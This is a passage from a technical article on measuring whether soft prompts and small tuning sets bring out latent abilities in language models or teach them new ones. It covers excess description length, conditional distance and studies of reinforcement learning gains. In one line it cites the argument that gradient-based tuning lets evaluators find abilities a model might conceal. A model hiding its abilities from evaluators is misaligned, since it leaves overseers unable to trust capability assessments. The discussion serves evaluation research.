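A soft prompt can add knowledge to a frozen model, if knowledge means information. Kuratov and colleagues put hundreds of random words into a single vector, and a frozen model reproduced them. A prompt can also do more than select a task the model has already done. Petrov and colleagues' prefix made a model sort numbers and add one, though the model had not been trained on that combination.

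A narrower claim holds up better: a soft prompt has to work with the operations that the frozen weights already perform. This is exactly true of attention in the first layer, and the experiments with counting repeats and pairs of coins suggest that it can be a real obstacle beyond that. But it rules out very little for a large model, which has many layers and has learned a wide range of operations. Nobody has a list of those operations or of the ways a prompt could combine them.

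To judge whether one step must come before another, PaLM probably had to compare the objects and actions in the two steps. If the narrower claim is right, PaLM could probably already do this, because ten input vectors are unlikely to have created that ability from nothing. But PaLM may not have already known which results of the comparison mean that the order is compulsory. A rule such as "a step that uses something must come after the step that makes it" is short enough to fit in a prompt, and could have been learned from thousands of labelled pairs. The theory therefore supports latent knowledge of what the steps involve more strongly than latent knowledge of temporal dependency itself.

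## How can one measure whether an ability was elicited or taught?

The size of a soft prompt doesn't show what it contains, so researchers have proposed two more informative measurements. Donoway and colleagues calculate how many bits of useful information a model takes from its tuning set. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, counts how many prompt vectors a model needs to reach a given loss. The reasoning behind both is that if a model already has an ability, bringing it out should take few bits or few vectors.

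### Excess description length

Excess description length, or EDL, builds on a link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of p, an ideal code based on its predictions takes −log₂ p bits to transmit that answer. This number is the ordinary training loss, expressed in bits. An answer with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with probability near 1 takes almost none.

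Donoway and colleagues explain the measure with two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has a complete tuning set, while Bob has only the questions. Both have the same untuned model and agree on exactly how to train it. Alice can give Bob a copy of her tuned model without sending any weights. She encodes the first answer using the model's own prediction and sends it, and then both of them train on that example. Their copies stay identical, so she can encode the second answer with the slightly better model, and so on. The length of her message is the sum of the losses on all the examples, each measured just before the model trains on it.

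Some of these bits remain necessary however much the model learns, because many answers are partly unpredictable. The final model's average loss on new test questions gives the size of this remainder per example. EDL is the total cost minus the remainder:

$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i-n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the final test loss.

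If a model's losses on four training examples are 1.0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 bits, they add up to 1.8 bits. With a final test loss of 0.2, the trained model would need 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 bits for four new examples, so the EDL is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0 bit. The first example contributed 0.8 bits of this, the second 0.2, and the last two nothing. Learning that one bit lowers the loss on each future question by 0.8 bits, from 1.0 to 0.2. Donoway and colleagues expect elicitation to produce this kind of large improvement from little information.

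Training usually goes over the same examples several times. Only the first pass counts towards the sum, because after that Bob has all the answers and can repeat the training by himself. Later passes still affect EDL by lowering the test loss. An older measure, surplus description length, subtracts the best loss that any model of the same kind could reach, which is usually unknown, whereas EDL can be computed from just the training log and a test set.

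EDL is noisy when the tuning set is small. If losses typically vary by 1 bit from one example to the next, their sum over ten examples varies by about 3 bits, so an EDL of 3 bits could be due to chance. Donoway and colleagues recommend reporting how much EDL varies across datasets or orderings. With ten examples, a researcher would need to average many runs.

### What a few examples can convey

Suppose the answers in a tuning set are coin flips. Encoding each answer takes 1 bit when the model first sees it, and the tuned model still needs 1 bit for each new one. The EDL is therefore zero, even if the model has memorised the whole set. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize* (2026) instead measures storage, using random tokens as training data because a model can predict them only by storing them.

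EDL is zero on coin-flip questions only if the untuned model starts with sensible probabilities. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 95% on such questions has an average loss of 2.2 bits instead of 1. Tuning removes this bias, and EDL includes the bits this takes, even though there was nothing to learn about the questions. PaLM may have had such a bias on TaskLAMA. If its EDL were measured there, repeating the measurement with shuffled answers would show how much comes from correcting the bias.

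A single example can be very useful if the model only has to identify which of several familiar rules applies. Suppose there are eight equally likely rules, and only one gives "yes" to a certain question. The model gives "yes" a probability of one in eight. If the answer is "yes", it takes 3 bits to encode and eliminates all but one rule. The model gets every later question right, so the EDL is 3 bits.

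But this is a lucky example. A "no" conveys only 0.19 bits and leaves seven rules. Weighted by probability, the two outcomes average 0.54 bits. Donoway and colleagues write that a label can carry much more information about the rule than the label's own entropy, which is the average number of bits needed to encode it. This is true of individual surprising labels, but on average a yes-or-no answer conveys at most 1 bit. The argument about elicitation still holds, because ten well-chosen yes-or-no answers can pick out one of 1,024 rules, and twenty can pick out one of about a million. If a model can already carry out the right rule, a very small tuning set may be enough to select it.

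Teaching looks different when a task consists of many separate pieces of knowledge. In Donoway and colleagues' model of this, there are K pieces, each example shows one of them at random, and learning a piece cuts the loss on questions about it by Δ bits. Let u = n/K be the average number of examples per piece. The expected EDL per example is then

$$\frac{\text{EDL}}{n}\approx\Delta\left(\frac{1-e^{-u}}{u}-e^{-u}\right)$$

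The table applies the formula to 100 pieces of 1 bit each. For comparison, the last column shows a model that only has to learn which of eight rules applies, which requires 3 bits in total.

| Examples | Pieces seen | Total EDL, teaching | Per example, teaching | Per example, choosing a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.5 bits | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 63% | 26 bits | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 179 | 83% | 53 bits | 0.30 | 0.02 |
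| 500 | 99% | 96 bits | 0.19 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100 bits | 0.10 | 0.003 |

After ten examples, the model being taught still fails on about 90% of test questions, so most of the bits it received have not yet improved its predictions. The number of bits per example peaks at about 1,790 examples and then falls, because most new examples repeat a piece the model already knows.

A rule that saves 1 bit on 5% of questions lowers the average loss by only 0.05 bits. EDL can therefore be low even when training taught the model a new skill, if few test questions require it.

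Answer format can make teaching look like elicitation. Because the format is quick to learn, the EDL per example may fall at first and rise only when the model begins to learn the skill. If the tuning set is too small, a researcher would see only the fall. Besides scoring only the answers, Donoway and colleagues suggest conveying the format beforehand through instructions or written examples.

### The curves for elicitation and teaching

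Donoway and colleagues use these cases, together with experiments, to predict how the two kinds of learning differ as the tuning set grows.

| | Elicitation | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| EDL per example as data grows | Falls from the start | Rises, then falls |
| Total EDL | Small for the improvement it brings | Large for the improvement it brings |
| EDL per trained parameter at which a small update falls behind full fine-tuning | About 0.01–0.1 bits | More than 1 bit |

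The shape of the first curve is informative only if the measurements start early enough, because both curves eventually fall. In the example with 100 pieces, a researcher who began at 500 examples would see only the fall. The thresholds in the last row come from experiments, and Donoway and colleagues describe the thresholds' theoretical basis as an open question.

EDL also depends on how the model is trained. Suppose a slower optimizer gives losses of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on the same four examples, and needs several more passes to reach the same test loss of 0.2. The losses sum to 2.8 bits and the EDL is 2.0 bits, twice the earlier value, although the data and the final test loss are the same. Donoway and colleagues regard this as a real difference in how efficiently a method learns from data, and advise using the same method in every comparison.

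Slow training is a particular problem with soft prompts, which Lester and colleagues trained for 30,000 steps. Suppose a prompt's loss stays at 1.0 bit per example throughout its first pass over 1,000 examples and drops to 0.2 only in later passes. Its EDL is about 800 bits, even though ten of those examples, repeated often enough, might have produced the same prompt. One remedy is to train a new prompt to completion on the first 10 examples, another on the first 30, and so on, and to use each one to predict the next batch. This takes more compute, but it measures what the examples convey instead of how fast the optimizer moves.

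A low EDL doesn't prove elicitation either. On Zhong and colleagues' questions about continents, BERT could gain 47 points by always answering "Antarctica". Naming one of seven continents takes fewer than 3 bits, so a model that learns quickly could pick up this answer from a few examples. The resulting low EDL would suggest elicitation, even though the information came from the tuning set and BERT with random weights did just as well. A fairer calculation would start from a model that already predicts each answer in proportion to how common it is, and count only the improvement beyond that.

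The same difficulty arises with any new rule that is short to describe, such as the combination of sorting and adding one in Petrov and colleagues' experiments. EDL measures how much more information a model needs to gain an ability. If it needs only a few bits, the model already had nearly everything required, but it may still have lacked the ability as a whole.

### Experiments on known and unknown skills

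Donoway and colleagues preview experiments on arithmetic and reasoning tasks with Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion, and a 1-billion-weight model called TinyStories. The predicted curves appeared across these models and tasks, and EDL fell to nearly zero when the researchers shuffled the labels.

In the most convincing experiment, the researchers first taught a model multiplication written with an operator, then measured EDL on a related target task. After this preparation, the target task produced the elicitation curve instead of the teaching curve it had produced without it, and needed 10 to 100 times less information. Because the researchers had taught the skill themselves, they could check the measure against a known answer, which nobody can do for PaLM's knowledge of everyday tasks.

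*Bits That Count*, a conference paper from 2026, extends the EDL results to reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to bring out much of a model's best performance on an ability it already had. Teaching a model to reach a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

Another way to limit what a tuning set can supply is to train very few weights. In 2025, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reported experiments in which researchers trained only a small, random selection of a model's weights and measured how much of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one this closed.

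| Parameters trained | Share of the gap closed | Most they can hold at 16 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 10–100 | Up to 50% | 160–1,600 bits |
| Thousands to tens of thousands | 95% | 16,000 bits or more |

The share of the gap closed followed an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of trained parameters grew. This pattern held across model families, model sizes and types of task, including in models trained to reason.

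The first row is strong evidence for elicitation. Ten numbers can't hold more than 160 bits from the tuning set, regardless of how many examples it contains or what the learning curve looks like. Some of the 50% may still come from learning the format or common answers, since both take few bits. The second row is much weaker evidence, because thousands of parameters can store new rules and many facts.

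A soft prompt with even one vector of 4,096 numbers belongs in the second row. To get the benefit of the first row, a researcher could fix a starting prompt and ten random directions, then train only how far the prompt moves in each direction. If such a prompt recovered much of PaLM's gain on TaskLAMA, very little of that gain could have come from the tuning pairs.

The amount of data matters too. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares fine-tuning on correct labels with fine-tuning on labels the model produced itself. With about 2,000 examples, the model's own labels gave 91–99% of the improvement that correct labels gave. With about 30,000, correct labels gave a further gain that the model's own labels did not match, probably because the model was learning something new, according to the post. TaskLAMA's roughly 24,000 training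 pairs are close to the larger figure.

### Conditional distance

Nordby measures the length of the soft prompt instead of the information in the examples. The conditional distance between a model M and a behaviour is the smallest number of prompt vectors that brings the loss down to a chosen threshold T:

$$C(M,D,T)=\min\{\,n : L(M,D,n)\le T\,\}$$

L(M, D, n) is the loss of model M on task data D with a trained soft prompt of n vectors. Nordby regards a behaviour as natural to the model if one vector is enough to produce it, and as distant if it takes hundreds. If no number is enough, the model may be unable to produce the behaviour from any input. Where there is no obvious threshold, Nordby looks for the point of saturation, after which another vector barely reduces the loss.

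Nordby prefers soft prompts to low-rank updates for this purpose because soft prompts don't change the model's internal operations. Training also has an advantage over written prompts when testing a model that might conceal an ability. Nordby argues that the model could hardly hide an ability from the optimizer, because the optimizer uses gradients from inside the model and the same kind of optimization produced the model.

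The experiments used three small models from the Pythia family, with 70, 160 and 410 million weights. The table lists some of the losses, in natural-log units (1 unit is 1.44 bits).

| Task and model | No prompt | 1 vector | 4 vectors | 16 vectors | 64 vectors | 1,024 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat one token, 70M | 19.1 | 1.81 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0 | – |
| Repeat a nine-token phrase, 70M | 13.3 | 6.42 | 2.37 | 1.16 | 0.005 | – |
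| Predict the next token, 70M | 3.41 | 3.43 | 3.42 | 3.42 | 3.41 | – |
| Predict the token eight places ahead, 70M | 27.8 | 21.2 | 11.2 | 10.0 | 9.75 | – |
| Find a path on a small board, 160M | 3.80 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.61 | – |
| Continue a chess game, 160M | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 | 0.91 |

Repeating one token is the clearest success. Even the smallest model did it almost perfectly with four vectors, and the 410M model reached a loss of 0.158 with one vector. Language models commonly develop a mechanism for continuing repeated patterns, so the prompt probably only had to activate it.

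The nine-token phrase took many more vectors. The model had to produce this same phrase throughout training, after all sorts of unrelated text, so the prompt had to contain the phrase, which came from the tuning set, as well as the cue to repeat it. The larger number of vectors therefore doesn't mean that repeating the phrase is further from what the model could already do.

Predicting the next token was a control. The models had spent their whole training on this task, so a soft prompt should have had nothing left to elicit. On text from the original training collection, prompts of up to 64 vectors brought no improvement in any of the three models. On a different collection of web text, the best gain was 0.02. Adding trained vectors therefore doesn't automatically lower the loss. But this result doesn't rule out that a soft prompt can teach, because ordinary text has few simple regularities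 that a large model has missed and a short prompt could supply, whereas a narrow task such as TaskLAMA may have many.

A large fall in loss can also be misleading. Without a prompt, the 70M Pythia model had a loss of 27.8 when predicting the token eight places ahead, because it was confidently predicting the next token instead. With a soft prompt of 64 vectors, its loss fell to 9.75, only slightly better than the 10.8 it would get by guessing evenly among its roughly 50,000 tokens. Nordby suspects that the prompt mostly pushed the model towards common tokens.

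The same problem arises in chess, where the 160M model's loss fell from 2.40 to 0.91, raising the typical probability it gave to the correct next token from about 9% to 40%. Yet even the best model often produced invalid moves. Nordby concludes that the models probably have little latent skill at chess, and that the prompts repurposed other mechanisms to improve surface features such as the way moves are written. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* similarly reports that two Qwen2.5 models had better validation loss after fine-tuning, while their reasoning barely improved or got worse. EDL and conditional distance are both calculated from losses, so either could show progress on a task that the model still can't do.

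The chess prompts also had far more trainable parameters than their length suggests. Nordby trained a small network for each vector to calculate it from the players' ratings, rather than training the vectors directly. With 768 numbers per vector and 128 hidden units per network, the 1,024 networks have about 100 million trainable parameters, well over half as many as the model itself. Training used 28 million tokens of chess games, and some of the fall in loss could easily have come from regularities learned from those games.

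### How reliable are the vector counts?

Nordby's other runs were also large, using 15 million tokens for next-token prediction on each collection, 30 million for repetition and 43 million for finding paths. But there wasn't enough computing power to continue most of them until the loss stopped falling. In the path task, the 160M and 410M models did worse with 64 vectors than with 16. Longer prompts shouldn't do worse when fully trained, since training could reduce the effect of the extra vectors to almost nothing. Training on the repetition task was unstable, and with 64 vectors the 70M model did worse on a five-token phrase than on the nine-token one. The number of vectors in these tests is therefore an upper limit on the true distance.

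The real distances may be much shorter. Kuratov and colleagues made Pythia 160M reproduce 80 tokens of a book from one vector, while Nordby's single vector left the same model with a loss of 4.04 on a nine-token phrase. The tasks differ, because Kuratov and colleagues trained a vector for one fixed text and Nordby's had to work after many different texts. But the gap is so wide that Nordby's main obstacle was probably optimization rather than the vector's storage space.

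The number of vectors is also an uneven measure across models of different sizes. A vector has 512 numbers in the 70M model and 1,024 in the 410M model, so each vector provides more numbers to tune in the bigger model. This may be part of the reason one vector worked so much better for the 410M model on the repetition task.

EDL and conditional distance can give conflicting results. Kuratov and colleagues stored hundreds of random words in one vector, which is the shortest possible conditional distance, but that vector had to supply about 4,500 bits. A short distance shows that a behaviour fits into a small prompt, but not that the model supplied it. EDL separates elicitation from teaching better because it measures how much information the examples contributed. Its weakness is that it assumes training extracts this information efficiently.

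Nordby's experiments provide most of the data needed to calculate both. None of the runs went through its whole dataset, so every training loss came from text the prompt had not yet been trained on. Subtracting the final test loss from each token's training loss and adding up the differences would give the EDL. Slow training would probably inflate it. If the average chess loss during training was just 0.1 above the final loss, the EDL would be about 4 million bits.

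### Repeating the temporal-dependency test

Yuan and colleagues' result for PaLM isn't enough to calculate either measure, but the accuracy gives an idea of the amounts of information involved.

A model that predicts from only the overall frequency of "yes" has a loss of about 1.00 bit per question. If tuned PaLM gave every answer it chose a probability of 78.6%, matching its accuracy, its loss was 0.75 bits, so tuning reduced the loss by 0.25 bits per question. If the prompt reached that level within the first 100 pairs, its EDL was at most 25 bits. If its loss fell steadily over all 24,000 pairs, its EDL was about 3,000 bits. Yuan and colleagues' result is compatible with either case because both end at the same accuracy.

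To tell them apart, a researcher would have to train prompts on tuning sets of increasing size, perhaps starting with 10 pairs, and record the probability of "yes" for each new pair before training on it. After a prompt is trained on some steps of planning a wedding, its loss may be lower on other pairs from that wedding than on pairs from a new task, which would make the EDL too low. The researcher can avoid this by measuring the loss on all of a task's pairs before training on any of them.

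Measuring conditional distance requires a different set of runs. The researcher would choose a target loss, such as 0.75 bits, and train prompts of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 vectors on the full training set. Each length would need several starting points and enough steps for the loss to stop falling. If one vector did as well as ten, judging dependencies would be close to something PaLM could already do. If only the longer prompts reached the target, the result would be hard to interpret, because the shorter ones could have failed from poor training.

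Either figure needs a baseline, because nobody knows how many bits or vectors it takes to teach PaLM an unfamiliar kind of dependency. Tuning on invented procedures would provide one. The multiplication experiment suggests another approach, which is to teach PaLM about temporal dependency from a separate dataset and then measure the EDL on TaskLAMA again. If PaLM already understood dependencies, the extra training should barely change the EDL. If the EDL dropped from thousands of bits to a few dozen, the original soft prompt had probably been teaching PaLM the ability.

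## Can a soft prompt or a small tuning set reproduce the gains of further training?

Most language models are trained further after learning from large amounts of text. Developers fine-tune them on worked examples and then, for mathematics and programming, often apply reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Scores can rise by nearly 20 points. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a soft prompt could give the model from before reinforcement learning the same gains without changing its weights. If it can, that model may already have been capable of most of what reinforcement learning seemed to add.

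### Soft prompts in place of reinforcement learning

The study used pairs of public models. The student was a model from just before reinforcement learning, and the teacher was the same model afterwards. The teacher answered a large set of questions, and a program threw out the wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues then trained a soft prompt of 256 vectors to make the frozen student assign high probability to the answers that remained. Training one model on another's output in this way is called distillation. They measured success by recovery, the share of the teacher's gain that the prompt reproduced:

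$$R=\frac{A_{S+P}-A_S}{A_T-A_S}$$

Here A_S is the student's score, A_T is the teacher's score, and A_{S+P} is the student's score with the soft prompt. A recovery of 100% means the prompted student did as well as the teacher.

Recovery was at least 90% in 22 of 23 settings, and in 15 the prompted student matched or beat its teacher. The models had between 7 billion and 35 billion weights. The settings covered mathematics, programming, and agent tasks, in which the model takes many steps using software tools. The table shows six of the settings.

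| Task and student | Student | Teacher | Student with soft prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-Swallow-8B | 63.68% | 83.01% | 82.28% | 96% |
| Mathematics, OLMo-3-7B | 42.97% | 60.72% | 60.13% | 97% |
| Programming, Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 55.73% | 69.39% | 69.56% | 101% |
| Programming, MiMo-7B | 50.17% | 52.87% | 52.55% | 88% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified), Qwen3-32B | 24.90% | 44.05% | 45.65% | 108% |
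| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1), Qwen3.6-27B | 43.45% | 46.07% | 48.69% | 200% |

The 200% in the last row reflects a difference of only a few tasks. Of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, the teacher solved two or three more than the unprompted student, and the prompted student solved about five more. The teacher gained less than 5 points in ten of the 23 settings, so the percentages for those settings are unreliable.

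Recovery is easiest to measure in the eight settings where the teacher gained at least 10 points. In seven of them, the prompted student recovered 96% to 108% of the teacher's gain, which supports the main result. The 92% recovery in the eighth is hard to interpret because the student also received the teacher's guesses about where the bugs were.

### How many vectors, and how many answers?

Zhang and colleagues also varied the length of the prompt for one mathematics student, GPT-OSS-Swallow-20B.

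| Prompt vectors | 2 | 8 | 32 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 51% | 74% | 90% | 93% | 88% |

Two vectors were enough to produce half of a gain of nearly 14 points. Kuratov and colleagues stored roughly 4,900 bits in one vector of Llama 3.1 8B, so two vectors might hold about 10,000 bits, or a little over a kilobyte. That is very little space for new mathematics, but it could hold a good deal of guidance on how to approach a problem.

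The tuning sets were much larger than the prompts. The runs in this table used 13,804 of the teacher's answers, and other runs with the same model used 28,946. One agent learned from 10,401 complete episodes from the teacher. Each mathematics answer is a full worked solution, so even at an average of 1,000 tokens, 28,946 of them would total about 29 million tokens. In one run, recovery rose quickly over about half of the first pass through the data and then levelled off. This fits elicitation, but half a pass is still about 15,000 solutions.

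The teacher's answers didn't all have to be right. In one run, only 69% of the 28,946 answers were correct, and recovery was still 90.5%, compared with 96.1% in a run where all were correct. Part of this difference may have another cause, because the two sets covered different numbers of questions. The prompt could learn how the teacher sets out a problem and works through it from wrong answers as well as right ones, and it evidently didn't improve the student by collecting correct results. Zhang and colleagues' analysis suggests that it did learn the teacher's way of working, since this prompt mainly made the student check its intermediate results.

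### Was the ability already in the student?

The prompt was trained on thousands of the teacher's solutions, which may contain methods the student had never used. A recovery of 96% therefore doesn't mean that 96% of the teacher's gain was latent in the student.

Most of the students had also been fine-tuned on examples after pretraining, so the ability that the prompt brought out may have come from that stage. In that case it would still count as latent knowledge of the frozen model, but it would be weak evidence of what a model learns from ordinary text.

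The recovery figures for individual settings are also somewhat too high, because Zhang and colleagues saved several versions of each prompt during training and reported the one that did best on the test. In a run with 13 saved versions, the best recovered 92.6% and the last only 85.7%. A separate experiment avoided this problem by always using the last version. Its four prompts, for mathematics, programming, science and following instructions, recovered 92.4% of their teachers' average gain. That is probably the fairest figure in the study, even though the researchers chose the training settings using one of the four tests.

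Nor did they run a random-model control, or the more informative comparison with a model that is fluent but knows less mathematics.

### Facts and reasoning

Zhang and colleagues then placed the four prompts one after another in the same student's input. They had trained each prompt separately, yet the combination raised the average score on the four subjects from 50.4% to 67.8%. Retraining the student's weights on all four teachers gave the same result. They also tested the combined prompts on other subjects, including TriviaQA, which tests factual recall without letting the model look anything up, and BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning puzzles.

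| | TriviaQA | BBEH |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 31.5% | 11.1% |
| Student with four soft prompts | 33.5% | 25.8% |
| Student retrained on all four teachers | 31.9% | 23.9% |
| Weights of the four teachers merged | 33.6% | 25.6% |

The prompts more than doubled the reasoning score but barely changed the number of facts recalled. Their training included no examples from either test, so the reasoning gain can't come from patterns in BBEH's answers. The prompts seem to have given the student a more effective way of working that also helped with unfamiliar problems. Some of the gain may only reflect fewer unfinished or wrongly formatted answers, which can contribute to a score as low as 11.1%.

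The science results point the same way. The student scored 49.2% on difficult science questions with the science prompt alone and 57.8% with all four prompts. Removing the mathematics prompt lowered the four-prompt score by 6.5 points, even though that prompt is unlikely to have contained much chemistry.

The contrast between facts and reasoning also appears with the two methods that changed the weights. It seems to reflect what the teachers had gained from reinforcement learning. Whether the student already had the ability therefore depends partly on whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

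### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning by giving them many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

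$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. By Li and Liu's definition, reinforcement learning that raised the success rate per attempt from 1% to 90% would be elicitation.

This is close to what Yue and colleagues found. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew, in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. During one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with a single attempt, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

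With so many attempts, a model could reach a correct answer by luck. Answers on AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working for the hardest problems that the models had solved. They could reach a verdict on six AIME problems, and the model without further training had produced at least one sound solution to five of them. Their programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

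They got a different result for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. The distilled model solved more problems than the model it started from at every number of attempts, and they concluded that distillation can bring in new ways of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues also used distillation, but each of their teachers was developed from its own student. If reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more frequent, such a teacher can add few solutions that the student couldn't produce with enough attempts. Zhang and colleagues drew 64 answers to every AIME problem in the four-subject experiment, so one could easily check this by counting the problems that the prompted student solves but the plain student never solved in its 64 attempts.

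*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning is not limited in this way when training follows a planned sequence of problems. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and leave open whether much longer training would take a model further.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed comparison in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They ran two versions of Qwen3-4B, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after, side by side on 120 AIME problems. The earlier version generated the solution, but wherever the two versions' top-ranked next tokens differed, it had to use the later version's token.

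| Who wrote the solution | Accuracy | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Untrained model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Untrained model, with the trained model's choices at disagreements | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but this was more than a tiny intervention. The mixed solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, so the untrained model received around 250 hints in each one from a model that could see the problem. The experiment shows that the untrained model could carry out nearly all of a good solution when steered at the right moments. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

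The word "Alright" is a much smaller hint and can't contain any mathematics, so the third of the gain it produced must have been latent. On these harder problems, adding a second token to "Alright" brought no further improvement, and most of the gain came from choices later in the solution. This limits the earlier finding, in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, that two fixed opening tokens can bring a model's reasoning close to that of its trained version.

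### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The dispute over what further training adds predates reasoning models. *LIMA* (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that training it to be a helpful assistant mainly teaches it which style and format to use. If so, a small set of examples should be enough, so the study assembled 1,000 questions and answers, varied in subject but uniform in style.

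Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving well beyond a thousand examples. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objected that nobody had shown how much of the change was superficial. It defined superficial changes as those a model can gain from retraining only its output layer, the last step, which turns internal vectors into word probabilities. By this standard, solving school mathematics problems required more than superficial changes.

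Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, restated the hypothesis so that researchers could measure it. They ask how long a computer program must be to reach a given score on a task, if it can use the pretrained model for free. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, the complexity is

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\operatorname{len}(P):\operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

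The program can contain a written prompt, compressed training examples or a small weight update, and every bit of these counts towards its length. The hypothesis is then that short programs are enough for many tasks that would otherwise need very long ones. The measure is related to excess description length, but it counts the whole adaptation instead of only the useful information in the examples. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, but any working program gives an upper limit on it.

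Very short programs can adapt a pretrained model enough to produce large gains. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) that adapts the model raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%, and one nearly 300 times as long raised it to 78.4%. A single prompt vector can hold roughly as many bits as the shorter program, so a soft prompt would have ample room for such an adaptation.

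For smaller models, the last part of the improvement required a much larger update. SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, reached its best GSM8K score only with an update of about 6 gigabytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept the critics' observation that a few examples seldom achieve everything training can, but they don't think it refutes the hypothesis, because a short program may still reach a high score. They also question retraining only the output layer, which produced neither short programs nor high scores. A model may contain knowledge that can't be read off directly at its last layer. This matters for soft prompts because they act at the input and can affect everything the later layers compute.

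The researchers also adapted a version of Olmo3-7B with random weights. Its best score on GSM8K was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained model, so the tuning data alone contributed almost nothing on this test. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions about things like length or layout, the random network reached 26.6%, more than a third of the pretrained model's 68.5%. Comparison with a random network is therefore more important for format-based tests than for mathematics.

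### Eight hundred examples, or one

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied the hypothesis to difficult mathematics by fine-tuning all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 problems with detailed solutions. The model's score on the 30 AIME problems from 2024 rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. When the same starting model was trained instead on 114,000 examples from another collection, it scored 50.2%, and with 100,000 examples from a third, its score fell to 6.5%. Ye and colleagues concluded that the ability was latent and that the examples served as templates for using it.

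Their best evidence is a second model. Qwen1.5-32B has the same architecture and number of weights, but its pretraining data contained less good material on mathematics and programming. After training on the same 817 examples, it scored 10.0%, so it gained at most 10 points, compared with 40.6 for the newer model. The examples could not produce the larger gain by themselves. This comparison is close to the control that Zhang and colleagues' study lacked, a fluent model that knows less about the subject.

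But "only 817 examples" understates what went into the training. The researchers started with tens of millions of problems and used strong reasoning models to select the hardest. Many of the solutions also came from such models, including DeepSeek-R1, which is not derived from Qwen2.5-32B. Training on the best-written solutions gave an AIME score about 15 points higher than training on the worst-written solutions to the same problems. The comparison between the two Qwen models shows that the result depended on earlier knowledge, but a model that knows more mathematics may also learn new methods faster from a good solution, so some of the reasoning could still have come from the examples.

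A model can learn much less from a single example. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B repeatedly on one problem. Training on one such problem raised its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one gave the same score. The model's average across six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7% with one problem and to 35.9% with all 1,209.

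Another problem that worked well was about the pressure of wind on a sail. The model could already solve it, answering 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of 128 attempts before training. The official answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong, since the exact value is closer to 12.70. Training on this problem also raised the model's scores in geometry and number theory, which a sail problem with an inaccurate answer can't have taught it. The gains didn't depend on a lucky choice of problem, because nearly every problem the researchers tried individually gave an improvement of about 30% or more.

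When Wang and colleagues removed the reward and only encouraged the model to vary its output more, its MATH500 score still rose by 27.4 points, almost three quarters of the full gain. This training used no labels, so the improvement can't have come from knowledge in them. But it may not have come from reasoning ability either. The researchers attribute most of the improvement for some of the problems, and a large part of the gain from the full training set, to the model learning to present its answer properly. The initial 36.0% was therefore a poor measure of how much mathematics the model could do.

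*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on one carefully chosen mathematics problem also improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology. A problem written to combine several subjects worked even better.

### Reasoning gains from 13 trained numbers

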